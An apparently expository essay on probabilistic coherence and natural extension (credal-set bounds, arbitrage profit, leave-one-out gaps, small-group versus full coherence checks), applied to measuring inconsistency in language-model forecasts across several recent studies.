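The idea long predates the name "natural extension". Walley and colleagues credit Boole with seeing in 1854 that stated probabilities usually fix only a lower and an upper bound for a new one. His most efficient method treated the probabilities of the possible worlds as unknowns in a system of equations and inequalities, then eliminated them one at a time. De Finetti solved the problem for unconditional probabilities in 1930 and later called his result the fundamental theorem of probability. Mundici (2021), in *De Finetti for Mathematics Undergraduates*, calls this theorem de Finetti's main contribution to Boole's problem. In 1965 the logician Theodore Hailperin described how to find the bounds by linear programming. In 1986 the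 computer scientist Nils Nilsson used the same calculation in what he called probabilistic logic, a way for a program to reason from sentences that are only probably true.

The statistician Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* made natural extension part of a general theory of probabilities that people can state only within limits. De Finetti might not have welcomed this. He wrote little about such theories, and *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision* (Vicig and Seidenfeld, 2011) describes his remarks as mostly critical.

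### Bounds from the credal set

The *credal set* contains all the probability distributions that agree with the stated probabilities. In the example, it contains every way of dividing the 0.20, the 0.30 and the 0.50 among their worlds. Let $F_j$ be 1 if the answer to a new question $F$ is "yes" in world $j$, and 0 otherwise. Its *lower probability* and *upper probability* are

$$\underline{P}(F) = \min_w \sum_j F_j\,w_j, \qquad \overline{P}(F) = \max_w \sum_j F_j\,w_j,$$

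where the weights $w$ range over the credal set. They have to meet the same constraints as in the coherence test, so each bound takes one more linear program with the same matrix. Every value between the bounds is also possible, because a mixture of two distributions in the credal set is itself in the credal set. If the answers so far are coherent, a further answer therefore keeps them coherent exactly when it lies within its bounds.

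The bounds apply to one new question at a time. Given the first two answers, A can be as low as 0.30 and B as low as 0, but not both at once, because "A or B" has a probability of 0.80. Anyone who wants to fill in several missing answers has to choose a value for one within its bounds, recompute the bounds for the next, and continue. Each step leaves a coherent set of answers, so there is always an allowed value for the next one.

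Conditional questions have bounds too. Together, the 0.80 and the 0.70 limit the probability of an early election given a rate cut. A rate cut without an election has a probability of 0.30, and a rate cut has a probability of at most 0.80. The probability of no election given a cut is therefore at least 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, so the forecaster can give an election a probability of at most 0.625 conditional on a cut.

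Some of the fixed checks are small cases of natural extension. The "and" check gives the bounds that two answers imply for a third. *Probability bounds of logical expressions*, the guide to an R package that computes such bounds, uses the same case as an example. *Boole's Conditions of Possible Experience and Reasoning under Uncertainty* derives general formulas for the bounds from the corners of a geometric solid. For coherent answers $x$ to "A or B" and $y$ to "not A, or C", the lower bound for "B or C" is $x + y - 1$.

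### The same bounds as prices

The second way to define natural extension uses the bets the forecaster has already accepted. At its stated probabilities, the forecaster should be willing to pay a total of $1.50 for two contracts, one on "A or B" and one on "not A, or C". At least one of these statements must be true, so the pair always pays at least $1. It pays a second dollar only when both are true, and in that case "B or C" is also true. After subtracting the guaranteed dollar, the forecaster is paying 50 cents for a chance at the second. A contract on "B or C" pays $1 whenever the second dollar is paid, so the forecaster should be willing to pay at least 50 cents for that contract.

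The lower probability is the highest price that such an argument can support:

$$\underline{P}(F) = \max_{\alpha,\,\lambda}\ \alpha \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_j - \alpha \ \ge\ \sum_i \lambda_i\,(M_{ij} - p_i) \ \text{ for every world } j.$$

The left side is the forecaster's gain from buying a contract on $F$ at price $\alpha$. The right side is its gain from bets on the questions it has answered, where a negative $\lambda_i$ means it sells. If the left side is never smaller than the right side, a forecaster that accepts the bets on the right has no reason to refuse the new one. The upper probability of $F$ is 1 minus the lower probability of "not $F$".

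No price found this way can exceed the minimum probability of $F$ over the credal set. Under any distribution in that set, the bets on the right have an average gain of zero, so the average gain on the left can't be negative, and the probability of $F$ is therefore at least $\alpha$. By linear programming duality, the highest such price equals the minimum, just as the arbitrage profit equals the smallest correction.

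The stakes $\lambda_i$ show which answers each bound depends on, so someone who doubts an answer can see which bounds it affects. The bound of 0.50 for "B or C" uses one contract on each of the two answers. The lower bound of 0.30 for A uses only the answer to "not A, or C", and the upper bound of 0.80 uses only the answer to "A or B".

### Forecasts given as intervals

A forecaster could also state bounds directly, such as a probability of 30% to 50% for a rate cut. In Walley's theory, the lower number is the highest price at which the forecaster would buy a contract, and the upper number is the lowest price at which it would sell one. *The fundamental theorem of prevision* (Lad, Dickey and Rahman, 1990) extends de Finetti's theorem so that the linear program accepts such bounds as inputs. Each interval replaces one of the equations that define the credal set with two inequalities.

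Intervals *avoid sure loss* if at least one distribution satisfies all of them. Otherwise, a trader can win whatever happens. Walley's stricter requirement, which he calls coherence, is that each bound must be *reachable*, meaning that some distribution in the credal set attains it exactly (*Normal cones corresponding to credal sets of lower probabilities*, 2022).

Suppose a forecaster gives A a probability of at least 0.40 and "A or B" at least 0.30. No trader can exploit these bounds, because a probability of 0.50 for each would satisfy both. But "A or B" can't be less likely than A, so the forecaster's bound on A implies that "A or B" also has a probability of at least 0.40. Natural extension therefore raises the 0.30 to 0.40. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) notes that such a correction is always available when the bounds avoid sure loss.

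The two requirements are equivalent for single probabilities. If each answer is both a buying price and a selling price, any distribution that satisfies these bounds also matches the answers exactly. *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss* (Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado, 2018) states this equivalence as a theorem. One test was therefore enough for the stock-return forecasts.

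A forecaster can express ignorance by giving a wide interval. Intervals also make the test easy to evade, since answering "0 to 100%" every time avoids sure loss and satisfies Walley's stricter requirement. Any score for interval forecasts would therefore need to reward narrow intervals, and the obvious way to do that is to use outcomes.

### Leaving out one answer at a time

Natural extension can also test questions that the forecaster *did* answer. The *leave-one-out test* hides one answer, computes the bounds that the others imply for it, and compares:

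1. Set aside the stated probability $p$ of one question.
2. Look for a distribution that agrees with all the other answers. If there is none, record that this question has no bounds and skip to step 5.
3. Minimize and maximize the probability of the question over all such distributions, which gives bounds $L$ and $U$.
4. Record the width $U - L$ and the *leave-one-out gap*, which is $L - p$ if the answer is too low, $p - U$ if it is too high, and zero otherwise.
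5. Put the answer back and continue with the next question.

A set of *n* answers takes at most 2*n* linear programs, because the first minimization also reveals whether a suitable distribution exists. The full set of three answers gives the following results:

| Answer set aside | Stated probability | Bounds from the other two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.80 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.15 |
| not A, or C | 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.55 | 0.15 |
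| B or C | 0.35 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.15 |

The test can show that a set of answers is incoherent, but not which answer is wrong. If the other answers imply bounds on a question and its own answer lies within them, some probability distribution agrees with all the answers, so the whole set is coherent. In an incoherent set, every answer that has bounds must therefore lie outside them.

A larger gap doesn't make an answer more suspicious either. Suppose a forecaster gives each of three events a 30% chance and gives "at least two of them happen" 60%. The expected number of events is 0.9, so the probability of at least two is at most 45%. The gap is 15 points for the "at least two" question and 30 points for each single event. The single events have larger gaps only because raising one of their probabilities by a point raises the limit by half a point.

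The test can sometimes narrow the search for a mistaken answer. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event, 50% to a paraphrase of it, and 60% to its negation. If we set aside the negation, the other two answers agree and imply 50% for it, 10 points below the forecaster's answer. If we set aside either of the others, the remaining pair still conflicts, so we can't compute bounds on the answer we removed. The negation is the only answer whose removal restores coherence, so it is the natural one to recheck. But the two answers of 50% could share a mistake, and the event's probability could really be 40%.

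**No gap can be smaller than the arbitrage profit.** To prove this, suppose that question $k$ has a gap of $g_k$. Some distribution agrees with all the other answers and gives question $k$ its nearest bound. Its implied probabilities $m_i$ differ from the stated ones by zero everywhere except at question $k$, where they differ by $g_k$. The arbitrage profit is the smallest value that the largest difference can take under any distribution, so

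$$\min_w \max_i |m_i - p_i| \ \le\ g_k.$$

In the example the profit is 0.05 and the gaps are 0.15. The factor of three arises because the winning bets use three contracts, one on each question, and the arbitrage profit is the gain per contract. In general, if the bets behind a bound use stakes of $\lambda_i$ on the other questions, the arbitrage profit is at least

$$\frac{g_k}{1 + \sum_i |\lambda_i|}.$$

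The gap is easier to explain to someone who wants to check a particular forecast. It measures how far that forecast would have to move if the others stayed the same, whereas the arbitrage profit allows for all of them moving at once.

### When the remaining answers conflict

The test fails if the log contains two separate conflicts. Suppose the forecaster also gave an unrelated event 0.50 and its negation 0.60, in addition to the incoherent answers about A, B and C. Whichever of the five answers we set aside, the other four are still incoherent, because removing one answer can resolve only one of the conflicts. None of the answers therefore has bounds, and the test reports no gaps, although the log contains more incoherence than before.

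The credal set is empty in this case, so it has no minimum or maximum. In the betting version, the forecaster has accepted bets that lose for certain, and accepts them at any scale. We can make the right side of the inequality as negative as we like by raising the stakes, so any price $\alpha$ satisfies it. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) sets the lower bound to plus infinity for every new bet. Similarly, in logic, a contradiction implies every statement.

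Conflicting conditional forecasts can cause errors that are harder to notice. In the example from Walley and colleagues where a forecaster gives *A* 0.6 and "not *A*" 0.5 on condition that *B* happens, the bets lose money only if *B* happens. Natural extension then gives "not *B*" a lower probability of 1, as if *B* were impossible. The forecaster never said that, but the result looks like an ordinary bound. Walley and colleagues advise checking that the forecasts are consistent, including that they avoid uniform loss, before computing any bounds.

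One remedy is to work with *maximal coherent subsets*. These are coherent groups of answers that would become incoherent if we added any of the others. In the three-answer example, each pair of answers is such a subset, and each pair implies different bounds for a rate cut:

| Answers kept | Bounds for A |
|---|---|
| "A or B" and "not A, or C" | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| "A or B" and "B or C" | 0.45 to 0.80 |
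| "not A, or C" and "B or C" | 0.30 to 0.65 |

A cautious user who doesn't know which answer to drop would report the whole range from 0.30 to 0.80. Only the values from 0.45 to 0.65 are consistent with all three pairs.

In the log with five answers, this method recovers the lost gaps. After setting aside "B or C", we can drop either half of the negation pair, and in both cases the answers about A, B and C again imply a lower bound of 0.50. The drawback is that each separate conflicting negation pair doubles the number of subsets, since we can drop either half, so ten such pairs would produce 1,024 subsets.

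The other remedy is to widen all the answers into intervals until they no longer conflict. This needs only one linear program, but it loses information. Widening every answer by 5 points reconciles 0.50 and 0.60, but it also lowers the bound for "B or C" from 0.50 to 0.40. An unrelated conflict therefore shrinks the gap from 0.15 to 0.05.

### Tolerance for noise

Widening is also a way to allow for noise. A forecaster whose answers vary from run to run doesn't stand behind any of them exactly, so we can replace each answer $p_i$ with the interval from $p_i - \varepsilon$ to $p_i + \varepsilon$. A distribution satisfies all the intervals if

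$$\Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\,w_j - p_i\Big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The smallest $\varepsilon$ that allows this is the smallest value that the largest difference can take. Minimizing the largest difference is the dual program for the arbitrage profit, so **the arbitrage profit is the smallest uniform widening at which the intervals avoid sure loss**.

In the example, a tolerance of 2 points widens the answers to the intervals 0.78 to 0.82, 0.68 to 0.72 and 0.33 to 0.37. The first two intervals imply that "B or C" has a probability of at least 0.46, which is 0.09 above the top of the third. Each additional point of tolerance narrows this gap by 3 points. At a tolerance of 5 points the gap disappears, and the smallest correction (0.75, 0.65 and 0.40) is the only coherent set of probabilities within the intervals.

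Walley and colleagues suggest the same uniform change as an automatic repair for inconsistent answers, but they prefer a version that shrinks every lower probability by the same percentage. A stated probability $p$ becomes the interval from $(1-\varepsilon)p$ to $(1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon$. This interval stays between 0 and 1, whereas a uniform widening of 5 points on each side turns a forecast of 1% into an interval that starts below zero. Repairing the three answers this way takes an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.07, so each interval is 7 points wide instead of 10.

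The smallest widening that works is a poor basis for further conclusions. With a widening of 5 points, the three answers imply a probability of 0.35 to 0.75 for a rate cut. With 10 points, they imply 0.25 to 0.85. The first range is narrower because only distributions at the very edge of the intervals remain in the credal set, not because it reflects better knowledge.

It is better to set the tolerance in advance, from repeated runs of the same question. It could be very small for GPT-OSS-120B, whose answers to Andrews and Sarkar barely varied between runs. Forecasters that search the web would need more. If some questions are noisier than others, we can give question $i$ its own scale $s_i$, such as the typical difference between runs, and look for the smallest $t$ at which the intervals from $p_i - t s_i$ to $p_i + t s_i$ are compatible. This also has a betting version, in which the trader's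 limit on total stakes becomes

$$\sum_i s_i\,|b_i| \le 1,$$

so bets on noisy answers use up more of the allowance. A result of $t = 3$ means that at least one answer has to move by three times its usual variation or more.

An interval test allows for the worst case, in which every error hides as much of the conflict as possible, whereas independent random errors partly cancel. If the three answers had independent errors with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points each, the sum 0.80 + 0.70 − 0.35 would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The sum exceeds its limit by 15 points, which is more than four standard deviations. An interval test is therefore less likely to mistake noise for incoherence than a statistical test with the same assumptions, but it misses more small conflicts. Neither test can use the variation between runs to detect an error that repeats on every run.

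### Choosing the next question

A coherence test normally ends in a pass or a fail, perhaps with a score. Bounds also show how easy it was to pass. Suppose the forecaster has answered only "A or B" and "not A, or C". These are the bounds for some questions we could ask next:

| New question | Bounds | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Will there be either a rate cut with an early election, or no cut and the minister's departure? | exactly 0.50 | 0 |
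| A | 0.30 to 0.80 | 0.50 |
| B or C | 0.50 to 1 | 0.50 |
| C | 0 to 0.70 | 0.70 |
| B | 0 to 0.80 | 0.80 |

The question at the top is the most demanding test because only one answer passes. It describes the worlds in which both earlier statements are true, and the forecaster has already committed to a probability of 0.50 for those. A question about the minister alone would be a weak test, because a number picked at random between 0 and 1 would pass four times in five.

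Demanding questions aren't always easy to spot by eye. In one of Walley and colleagues' examples, someone gives a probability of 0.6 to one event and 0.4 to "either the first event doesn't happen, or a second event does". The probability that the first event happens without the second is therefore 0.6. This equals the first event's total probability, so the probability that both happen must be 0, and even a forecast of 1% would be incoherent.

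The width of the bounds is only a rough guide, since forecasters don't answer at random. A and "B or C" have equally wide bounds, but a forecaster that considers both a resignation and an early election unlikely will give "B or C" a low number and fail. To find contradictions, the best question is one whose bounds exclude the answer we expect. Anyone who chooses questions this way should report it, because the failure rate will be higher than on questions users happen to ask.

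A different aim is to learn more about one particular event. Walley and colleagues describe a tournament in which three football teams, X, Y and Z, each play one another once. A subject gives probabilities for all 27 combinations of wins, draws and losses, which together imply that X has a 32.5% to 53% chance of winning the tournament. The range is wide because in five of the combinations the results alone don't settle whether X wins, which then depends on goals or a random choice. The subject then gives rough ranges for X's chances in those five cases, such as 25% to 75% if X draws with Y and both beat Z. These answers narrow the overall range to 39.55% to 49.45%, less than half its original width, even though the range for three draws is 0 to 100%. Seven of the remaining 9.9 percentage points come from two cases, three draws and X drawing with Y while both beat Z, so a narrower range for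 either would help most.

When only a log remains, nobody can ask another question, but the widths of the bounds still show how much a clean result means. If the questions are all unrelated, every answer has bounds of 0 and 1, so all the gaps are zero whatever the model answered, and the result is not useful evidence of coherence.

The width of the bounds also helps explain why Andrews and Sarkar found more incoherence in linked questions about two stocks than in dispersed ones. In the linked set, if the other answers are coherent, the bounds for an answer about both stocks have a width of zero, so only one value is coherent. In the dispersed set, that answer only has to be no larger than the probability of the relevant range for stock A, so a small error could easily go unnoticed.

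These bounds use only logic and the stated answers. An added assumption, such as that the central bank ignores the finance minister's future, could narrow them, but the narrower bounds would also depend on judgment.

### Use on language models so far

Researchers have applied natural extension to language models mainly in its simplest form, through fixed checks such as the "and" check. They chose the questions for these checks so that a standard formula would give the bounds.

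Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proposes the general version as an audit. A model would give intervals instead of single probabilities, and training would teach it to approximate the bounds that its other answers imply. A linear program would compute the exact bounds and check the model's intervals against them. A wide interval can honestly express ignorance, but even wide intervals are incoherent if no single distribution fits them all. To keep the model from defaulting to "0 to 100%", Dragonevskiy would add a penalty based on questions with known answers. The claim that this would produce intervals of the right width is a conjecture, and the paper leaves interval forecasts to later work.

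The paper's experiments instead measure guaranteed profits on small groups of single probabilities, where a low median profit can mean little. The median profit for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.0001 across several kinds of groups, but 0.105 on negation pairs when the model had to answer "true" or "false" in English. Dragonevskiy explains that a model that gives nearly every statement an extreme probability can easily satisfy the paraphrase, "and" and transitivity groups, and that these groups pulled down the median.

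Neither Dragonevskiy nor Andrews and Sarkar report leave-one-out gaps. Andrews and Sarkar's data would be a convenient place to start, because they include 14 related answers for each stock-day and the possible worlds are known. Any 13 of those answers determine the remaining one exactly if the 13 are coherent. But only three of the answers can vary independently, so a couple of counting errors would often make the other 13 incoherent. The test would probably need to allow a small tolerance or start with coherent subsets.

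## Why every small group can pass while the whole set fails

Suppose a forecaster answers six questions about three bills before a parliament. It gives each bill a 50% chance of passing this year and each pair of bills a 0% chance of both passing. When two events each have a 50% chance, the "and" check allows any probability from 0% to 50% for both happening, so the answers for every pair satisfy it. But if no two bills can both pass, the probabilities of the three bills can add up to at most 100%, and here they add up to 150%.

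A trader can profit from this by selling a sixth of a contract on each bill and buying a sixth of a contract on each pair. The sales bring in 25 cents and the purchases cost nothing.

| Bills that pass | Trader pays on single bills | Trader receives on pairs | Trader keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 25 cents |
| one | 16.7 cents | 0 | 8.3 cents |
| two | 33.3 cents | 16.7 cents | 8.3 cents |
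| all three | 50 cents | 50 cents | 25 cents |

The arbitrage profit is therefore 1/12, or about 0.083. No other bets can guarantee more, because changing each answer by 1/12 is enough to make the set coherent. The corrected answers are 5/12 for each bill and 1/12 for each pair. They come from putting weight 1/4 on each world in which exactly one bill passes and 1/12 on each world in which exactly two pass.

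The six answers are incoherent together, but any five of them are coherent. For example, if we drop the answer about bills 1 and 3 together, the other five are consistent with a 50% chance that only bill 2 passes and a 50% chance that only bills 1 and 3 pass. Similarly, any two of the answers about the rate cut, the finance minister and the early election are coherent, but all three together are not.

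The mathematician Ernst Specker turned this puzzle into a parable in 1960, and *Specker's Parable of the Over-protective Seer* (Liang, Spekkens and Wiseman, 2010) retells it. A seer shows each of his daughter's suitors three closed boxes and asks which of them contain a gem. Each box can only be full or empty, so every suitor has to make the same prediction for at least two of them. The seer has him open two such boxes, and one always turns out to be full and the other empty. Any two boxes are like two of the bills, of which the forecaster says exactly one will pass. The story avoids a contradiction because nobody can open the third box once two are open. Specker was interested in quantum physics, where making one measurement can rule out making another. The forecasts about the bills can't avoid the contradiction this way, because by the end of the year each bill will either have passed or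 not.

### What the "and" checks leave out

With three events *E*, *F* and *G*, the six answers determine the weight of every possible world except for one unknown, the probability that all three events happen. *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) studies the coherence of this combination of questions, including cases where the events are conditional. For ordinary events, we can find the condition by asking when some value of the unknown makes all eight weights nonnegative. The answers have to pass the three "and" checks and satisfy four more inequalities. The bills violate the first of these:

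$$P(E) + P(F) + P(G) - P(E \text{ and } F) - P(E \text{ and } G) - P(F \text{ and } G) \le 1.$$

The other three have the form

$$P(E \text{ and } F) + P(E \text{ and } G) - P(F \text{ and } G) \le P(E).$$

A forecaster could break this second kind by giving *E*, *F* and *G* 50% each, "*E* and *F*" and "*E* and *G*" 40% each, and "*F* and *G*" 10%. Each pair passes its check. But *F* and *G* each take up 40 of the 50 percentage points in which *E* happens, so they must overlap in at least 30 of them, and the 10% forecast for "*F* and *G*" is too low.

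### The ladder theorem

Dragonevskiy proves a general result about tests on small groups. Let $A_k$ be the largest profit a trader can guarantee when all the bets have to fall within one group of at most $k$ questions. The equality between arbitrage profit and smallest correction holds inside each group, so

$$A_k = \max_{|S| \le k}\ \min_{w}\ \max_{i \in S}\ \Big|\sum_j M_{ij}\,w_j - p_i\Big|,$$

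where $S$ is a group of questions and $w$ is a set of weights on the possible worlds. Since extra questions can't lower the profit, this gives a ladder of increasingly strict tests:

$$A_2 \le A_3 \le \dots \le A_n.$$

$A_n$ is the ordinary arbitrage profit for a set of $n$ questions. In the bills example, $A_2$ through $A_5$ are zero and $A_6$ is 1/12.

Small groups can pass when the whole set fails because the formula lets each group use its own weights, whereas coherence requires a single set of weights that works for every question. The set of answers that pass every test on groups of up to $k$ questions can therefore be larger than the set of coherent answers. The two sets are guaranteed to be the same only when $k = n$. Dragonevskiy's definition counts only groups that match a known rule of inference, such as negation or transitivity. Under this definition, passing every test up to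 $k = n$ amounts to full coherence only if the whole set counts as one of these groups.

The geometry is much older, and Dragonevskiy claims only that the link between group size and the limits on the trader is new. Machine learning researchers met the same problem when looking for the most probable state of many connected variables. *MAP estimation via agreement on (hyper)trees* distinguishes the *marginal polytope*, the set of probabilities that some joint distribution can produce, from a larger set that only requires the probabilities for pairs to fit those for single variables. This larger set, the *local polytope*, can have additional corners with fractional coordinates, according to *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* (2012). The answers about the three bills, with coordinates of 1/2 and 0, are one of these corners.

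In 1990, Sherali and Adams introduced a series of sets between the two. *Convergence Rates of Smooth Message Passing with Rounding in Entropy-Regularized MAP Inference* (2019) describes how each set lies inside the one before, until the last equals the marginal polytope. Their method counts the underlying events in a group instead of the questions, and it is stricter than testing groups separately. *Lower bounds for CSP refutation by SDP hierarchies* (2016) defines it as giving every group of up to $r$ variables a full joint distribution, where the distributions of overlapping groups must agree on the variables they share.

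To see the difference, imagine five bills arranged in a ring. The forecaster gives each bill 50% and gives each pair of neighbours a 0% chance of both passing. At most two of the five can pass without two neighbours passing, but the probabilities add up to 250%. Any four of the bills are coherent if we test them alone. The method of Sherali and Adams finds the contradiction with groups of three:

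1. In the group of bills 1, 2 and 3, bill 2 passes exactly when bill 1 fails, and bill 3 passes exactly when bill 2 fails. So bills 1 and 3 always have the same fate.
2. The group of bills 1, 3 and 4 has to agree with this. Bill 4 passes exactly when bill 3 fails, so it also passes exactly when bill 1 fails.
3. In the group of bills 1, 4 and 5, bill 5 then has the same fate as bill 1. But they are neighbours, and the forecaster said that they never both pass.

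For a fixed group size, the work grows only as a power of the number of variables, and that power rises with group size. This kind of deduction isn't possible when each group is tested separately. Since a ring can have any odd number of bills, no fixed group size is enough for separate tests.

A forecaster with limited computing power can be coherent on question sets of any size, for example by reusing the same 400 simulations for every question. Dragonevskiy argues from the ladder that no such forecaster could be coherent beyond some group size, because checking full coherence is computationally intractable in general. This doesn't follow, because giving coherent answers can be much easier than checking whether someone else's are coherent.

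Training a model on groups of one size should also make it more coherent on new groups of that size but not on larger ones. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to avoid contradictions between pairs of answers, then tested it on three-question patterns it had not been trained on. In the first experiment, the average profit on "and" groups barely changed, from 0.070 to 0.069, as predicted. In the second, the profit on transitivity groups (if X is higher than Y and Y is higher than Z, then X is higher than Z) fell from 0.0036 to 0.0015, contrary to the prediction. That profit was already tiny before training, so the drop is weak evidence that coherence on pairs spreads to larger groups.

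### When small groups are enough

Passing every "and" check guarantees coherence if the graph of events has no loops. In this graph, each event is a point, and a line connects two points if the forecaster also gave a probability for both events happening. *Alternating Directions Dual Decomposition* states the equivalent result that the local polytope is exact when the graph is a tree.

If the forecaster had never answered the question about bills 1 and 3 together, we could build a joint distribution one bill at a time. We would decide bill 1 at random, decide bill 2 using its stated relation to bill 1, then decide bill 3 using its stated relation to bill 2. The question about bills 1 and 3 adds a direct relation between the first and last bills, and the forecaster's answer may not fit this distribution.

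*Information algebras in the theory of imprecise probabilities* (2021) gives a condition that also covers larger groups, the *running intersection property*. Groups have this property if they can be ordered so that the questions each new group shares with earlier groups all appear together in one of those earlier groups. If groups with this property agree on their overlaps, they are compatible as a whole. The three pairs of bills don't have the property because, in any order, the last pair shares one bill with the first pair and its other bill with the second.

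### Forecasts assembled from several components

Overlaps are useful because they carry information from one group to the next. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, studies systems without overlaps, in which a program splits a problem among several components, such as different language models. Each component answers its own questions, and the program combines the answers without changing them.

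Kotawala proves that coherent components guarantee a coherent whole only when every combination of their coherent answers is also coherent, meaning that no constraint links the questions of different components. If a constraint rules out some combination, each component could give its part of that combination and be coherent by itself, but the whole would be incoherent. Components with linked questions may still happen to give compatible answers, but their individual coherence does not guarantee it.

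Averaging avoids the problem. If every component answers all the questions coherently, the average of their answers is coherent too. But a system with four components then needs four times as many answers as it would if the components divided the questions among themselves.

Kotawala gives an example in which four probabilities add up to 250%. The question is whether infrastructure, model labs, applications or "other" will be the sector that produces the largest initial public offering by a US artificial intelligence start-up in 2026. Four models each received one option as a separate yes/no question, without being shown the other three. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a probability of 0.39, GPT-5.4 nano 0.73, Llama 3.3 70B 0.67 and GPT-5.4 mini 0.71. A trader could sell a quarter of a contract on each option at these prices and guarantee a profit of 0.37.

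Kotawala describes the four answers as well calibrated for the separate questions, but they can't all be well calibrated as forecasts of the same event. If exactly one option can win, the correct probabilities add up to 1, and these answers are on average 37 percentage points too high. A single yes/no answer is always coherent, so local coherence doesn't measure their quality here.

This was the worst of 100 such questions. The totals were close to 1 when the options were familiar. For the party of the next US president, for example, the answers were 0.46, 0.53 and 0.02. A model that is shown only one option can often infer the alternatives in an election, but not in a question about AI start-ups.

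### How often mixing coherent answers fails

Kotawala's main experiment used 469 groups of questions. Most came from Paleka and colleagues' benchmark and tested negation, "and" or "or". The other 67 were *partitions*, sets of alternatives where exactly one must occur, from the prediction market Polymarket. Four models answered every question, and Kotawala adjusted each model's answers to be coherent within each group. A program then chose at random which model's answer to use for each question. Doing this four times per group gave 1,876 sets of mixed answers, and any incoherence in them had to come from the mixing.

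| Relation | Combined groups | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Partition | 268 | 94% |
| Negation | 536 | 66% |
| Or | 536 | 43% |
| And | 536 | 33% |

The random draws limit how high these rates can be. For an event and its negation, both answers come from the same model about a quarter of the time, and those pairs can't fail. So nearly nine in ten of the pairs that combined two models were incoherent. Most partitions have three or more alternatives, and the answers rarely all come from one model, so 94% is close to the highest possible rate. The rates for "and" and "or" are lower, as is usual for checks that accept a range of answers.

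Kotawala counts any deviation from coherence, however small, so the size of the deviations is more informative than their number. Size here is the straight-line distance from the combined answers to the nearest coherent ones. For partitions it averaged 0.118, which for four alternatives typically means that the probabilities add up to about 24 percentage points more or less than 100%. Some contradictions were much larger. In one negation pair, Claude Haiku gave the event 84% and Llama gave its negation 89%.

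Differences between models caused much of the problem. When Kotawala replaced the four models with four runs of Claude Haiku, the average distance fell by 40 to 78%, depending on the relation. In a smaller test with three of the models, averaging 32 samples per answer instead of 8 made almost no difference. More samples give a better estimate of each model's typical answer, but they don't remove the differences between models.

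Kotawala repeated the experiment on the partitions with four stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The share of incoherent groups rose slightly, to 97.8%, but the average distance fell by 39%, to 0.072. With four alternatives, that distance means the total is off by about 14 percentage points. The share of incoherent groups includes even tiny deviations, so it is not good evidence that stronger models have made no progress. GPT-5.5 also ran with its reasoning switched off, and the rerun did not cover the other three relations.

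The incoherence almost disappeared when one component had access to the whole problem. In another test with 100 partitions, a planning model could query the other models any number of times before submitting a final set of probabilities. With GPT-5.5 as the planner, all 200 sets were coherent, but the system needed six to seven calls for each alternative instead of one.

### The case for small checks

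If the questions in a small group really are related as supposed, a failed check on that group proves that the whole set of forecasts is incoherent, because the set includes that group.

Small checks also take little computation. A hundred questions form 161,700 groups of three, and each group has at most eight possible combinations of answers. A computer can test all the groups quickly, but the full program may have too many possible worlds to list.

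A contradiction that only appears in a large group may also be less serious. Suppose a set of $N$ answers is incoherent but becomes coherent if we remove any one of them. The arbitrage profit is then at most $1/N$. To see why, consider the question with the smallest stake in the trader's best set of bets. That stake can't exceed $1/N$. Some distribution agrees with all the other answers, so under it the trader breaks even on average on every other bet. The average profit, and therefore the guaranteed profit, is at most the stake on that one question. In a ring of 51 bills, which involves 102 answers, the profit is only about 0.005, small enough to come from rounding to the nearest percent. However, a large set can contain many overlapping contradictions like this, and a trader who bets on all of them may earn more than any single one allows.

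Another advantage of small groups is that a failed check identifies the relation that broke. In one of Kotawala's "or" groups, the combined answers gave the first event 2%, the second 74% and "either of them" 3%. The error is easy to see, because "either" must be at least as likely as the second event. A set of 102 bets on a ring of bills is harder to interpret. Scores for small groups can also show which subjects a model is inconsistent about. Dragonevskiy sorted pairs of negated or reworded statements by topic and found that Qwen2.5-7B had a median profit of zero on capital cities and people's ages. On the heights of mountains and the lengths of rivers, the medians were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair. The model's low median over all groups did not show this difference.

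Finally, small checks are less vulnerable to mistakes in the relations themselves. Both Kotawala's method and the full linear program require someone to supply all the relations between the questions. Kotawala suspects that even in a curated benchmark, a few "or" questions resolved in ways that the supposed relation rules out. If each relation has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a check that uses one relation is sound 99% of the time. A program that uses 100 relations has a 37% chance of having them all right, and a single error can make it report a contradiction that doesn't exist. If a small check uses a mistaken relation, the checks that don't use that relation are still valid.

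## Finding the possible worlds and keeping the computation feasible

The linear program needs a list of possible worlds, and every relation between questions shortens that list. The list will be wrong if somebody misjudges a relation, and even a correct list may be too long for a computer to write out.

### Where the relations come from

The safest method is to define the possible worlds first. Andrews and Sarkar divided a stock's return into four ranges so that every return fell in exactly one, and nobody had to judge which answers were compatible.

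Kotawala collected markets that the prediction site Polymarket groups under one event. If the markets were a series of rising thresholds, Kotawala treated them as a chain in which passing a high threshold implies passing the lower ones. If they were a list of candidates and exactly one of them won, Kotawala treated them as a partition. But a list is a partition only if exactly one of its candidates had to win, and the result doesn't show that. Suppose a market lists five candidates for a party's leadership, and one of them beats a strong unlisted rival. Kotawala's rule would treat the five as a partition, even though the rival could have won. A forecaster that gave the five a total of 90% was coherent, but the program would wrongly report a guaranteed profit of 0.02 from buying a fifth of a contract on each candidate.

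A second method uses one model call to write the related questions and another to verify them. Paleka and colleagues say that only the newest models of the time could write rules for a combined question that matched the rules of its parts. They considered listing the original questions with their rules and stating how to combine them, which would have guaranteed the relation between the questions. They decided against it partly because forecasters might respond differently to such an unnatural format.

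Yuan and colleagues report how often this kind of verification rejects a group. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the related questions, and a model acting as judge decided which groups to keep:

| Relation | Groups proposed | Groups approved |
|---|---|---|
| Event and negation | 1,581 | 1,580 |
| Chain of increasingly general events | 1,587 | 1,562 |
| Alternatives of which exactly one must occur | 404 | 369 |

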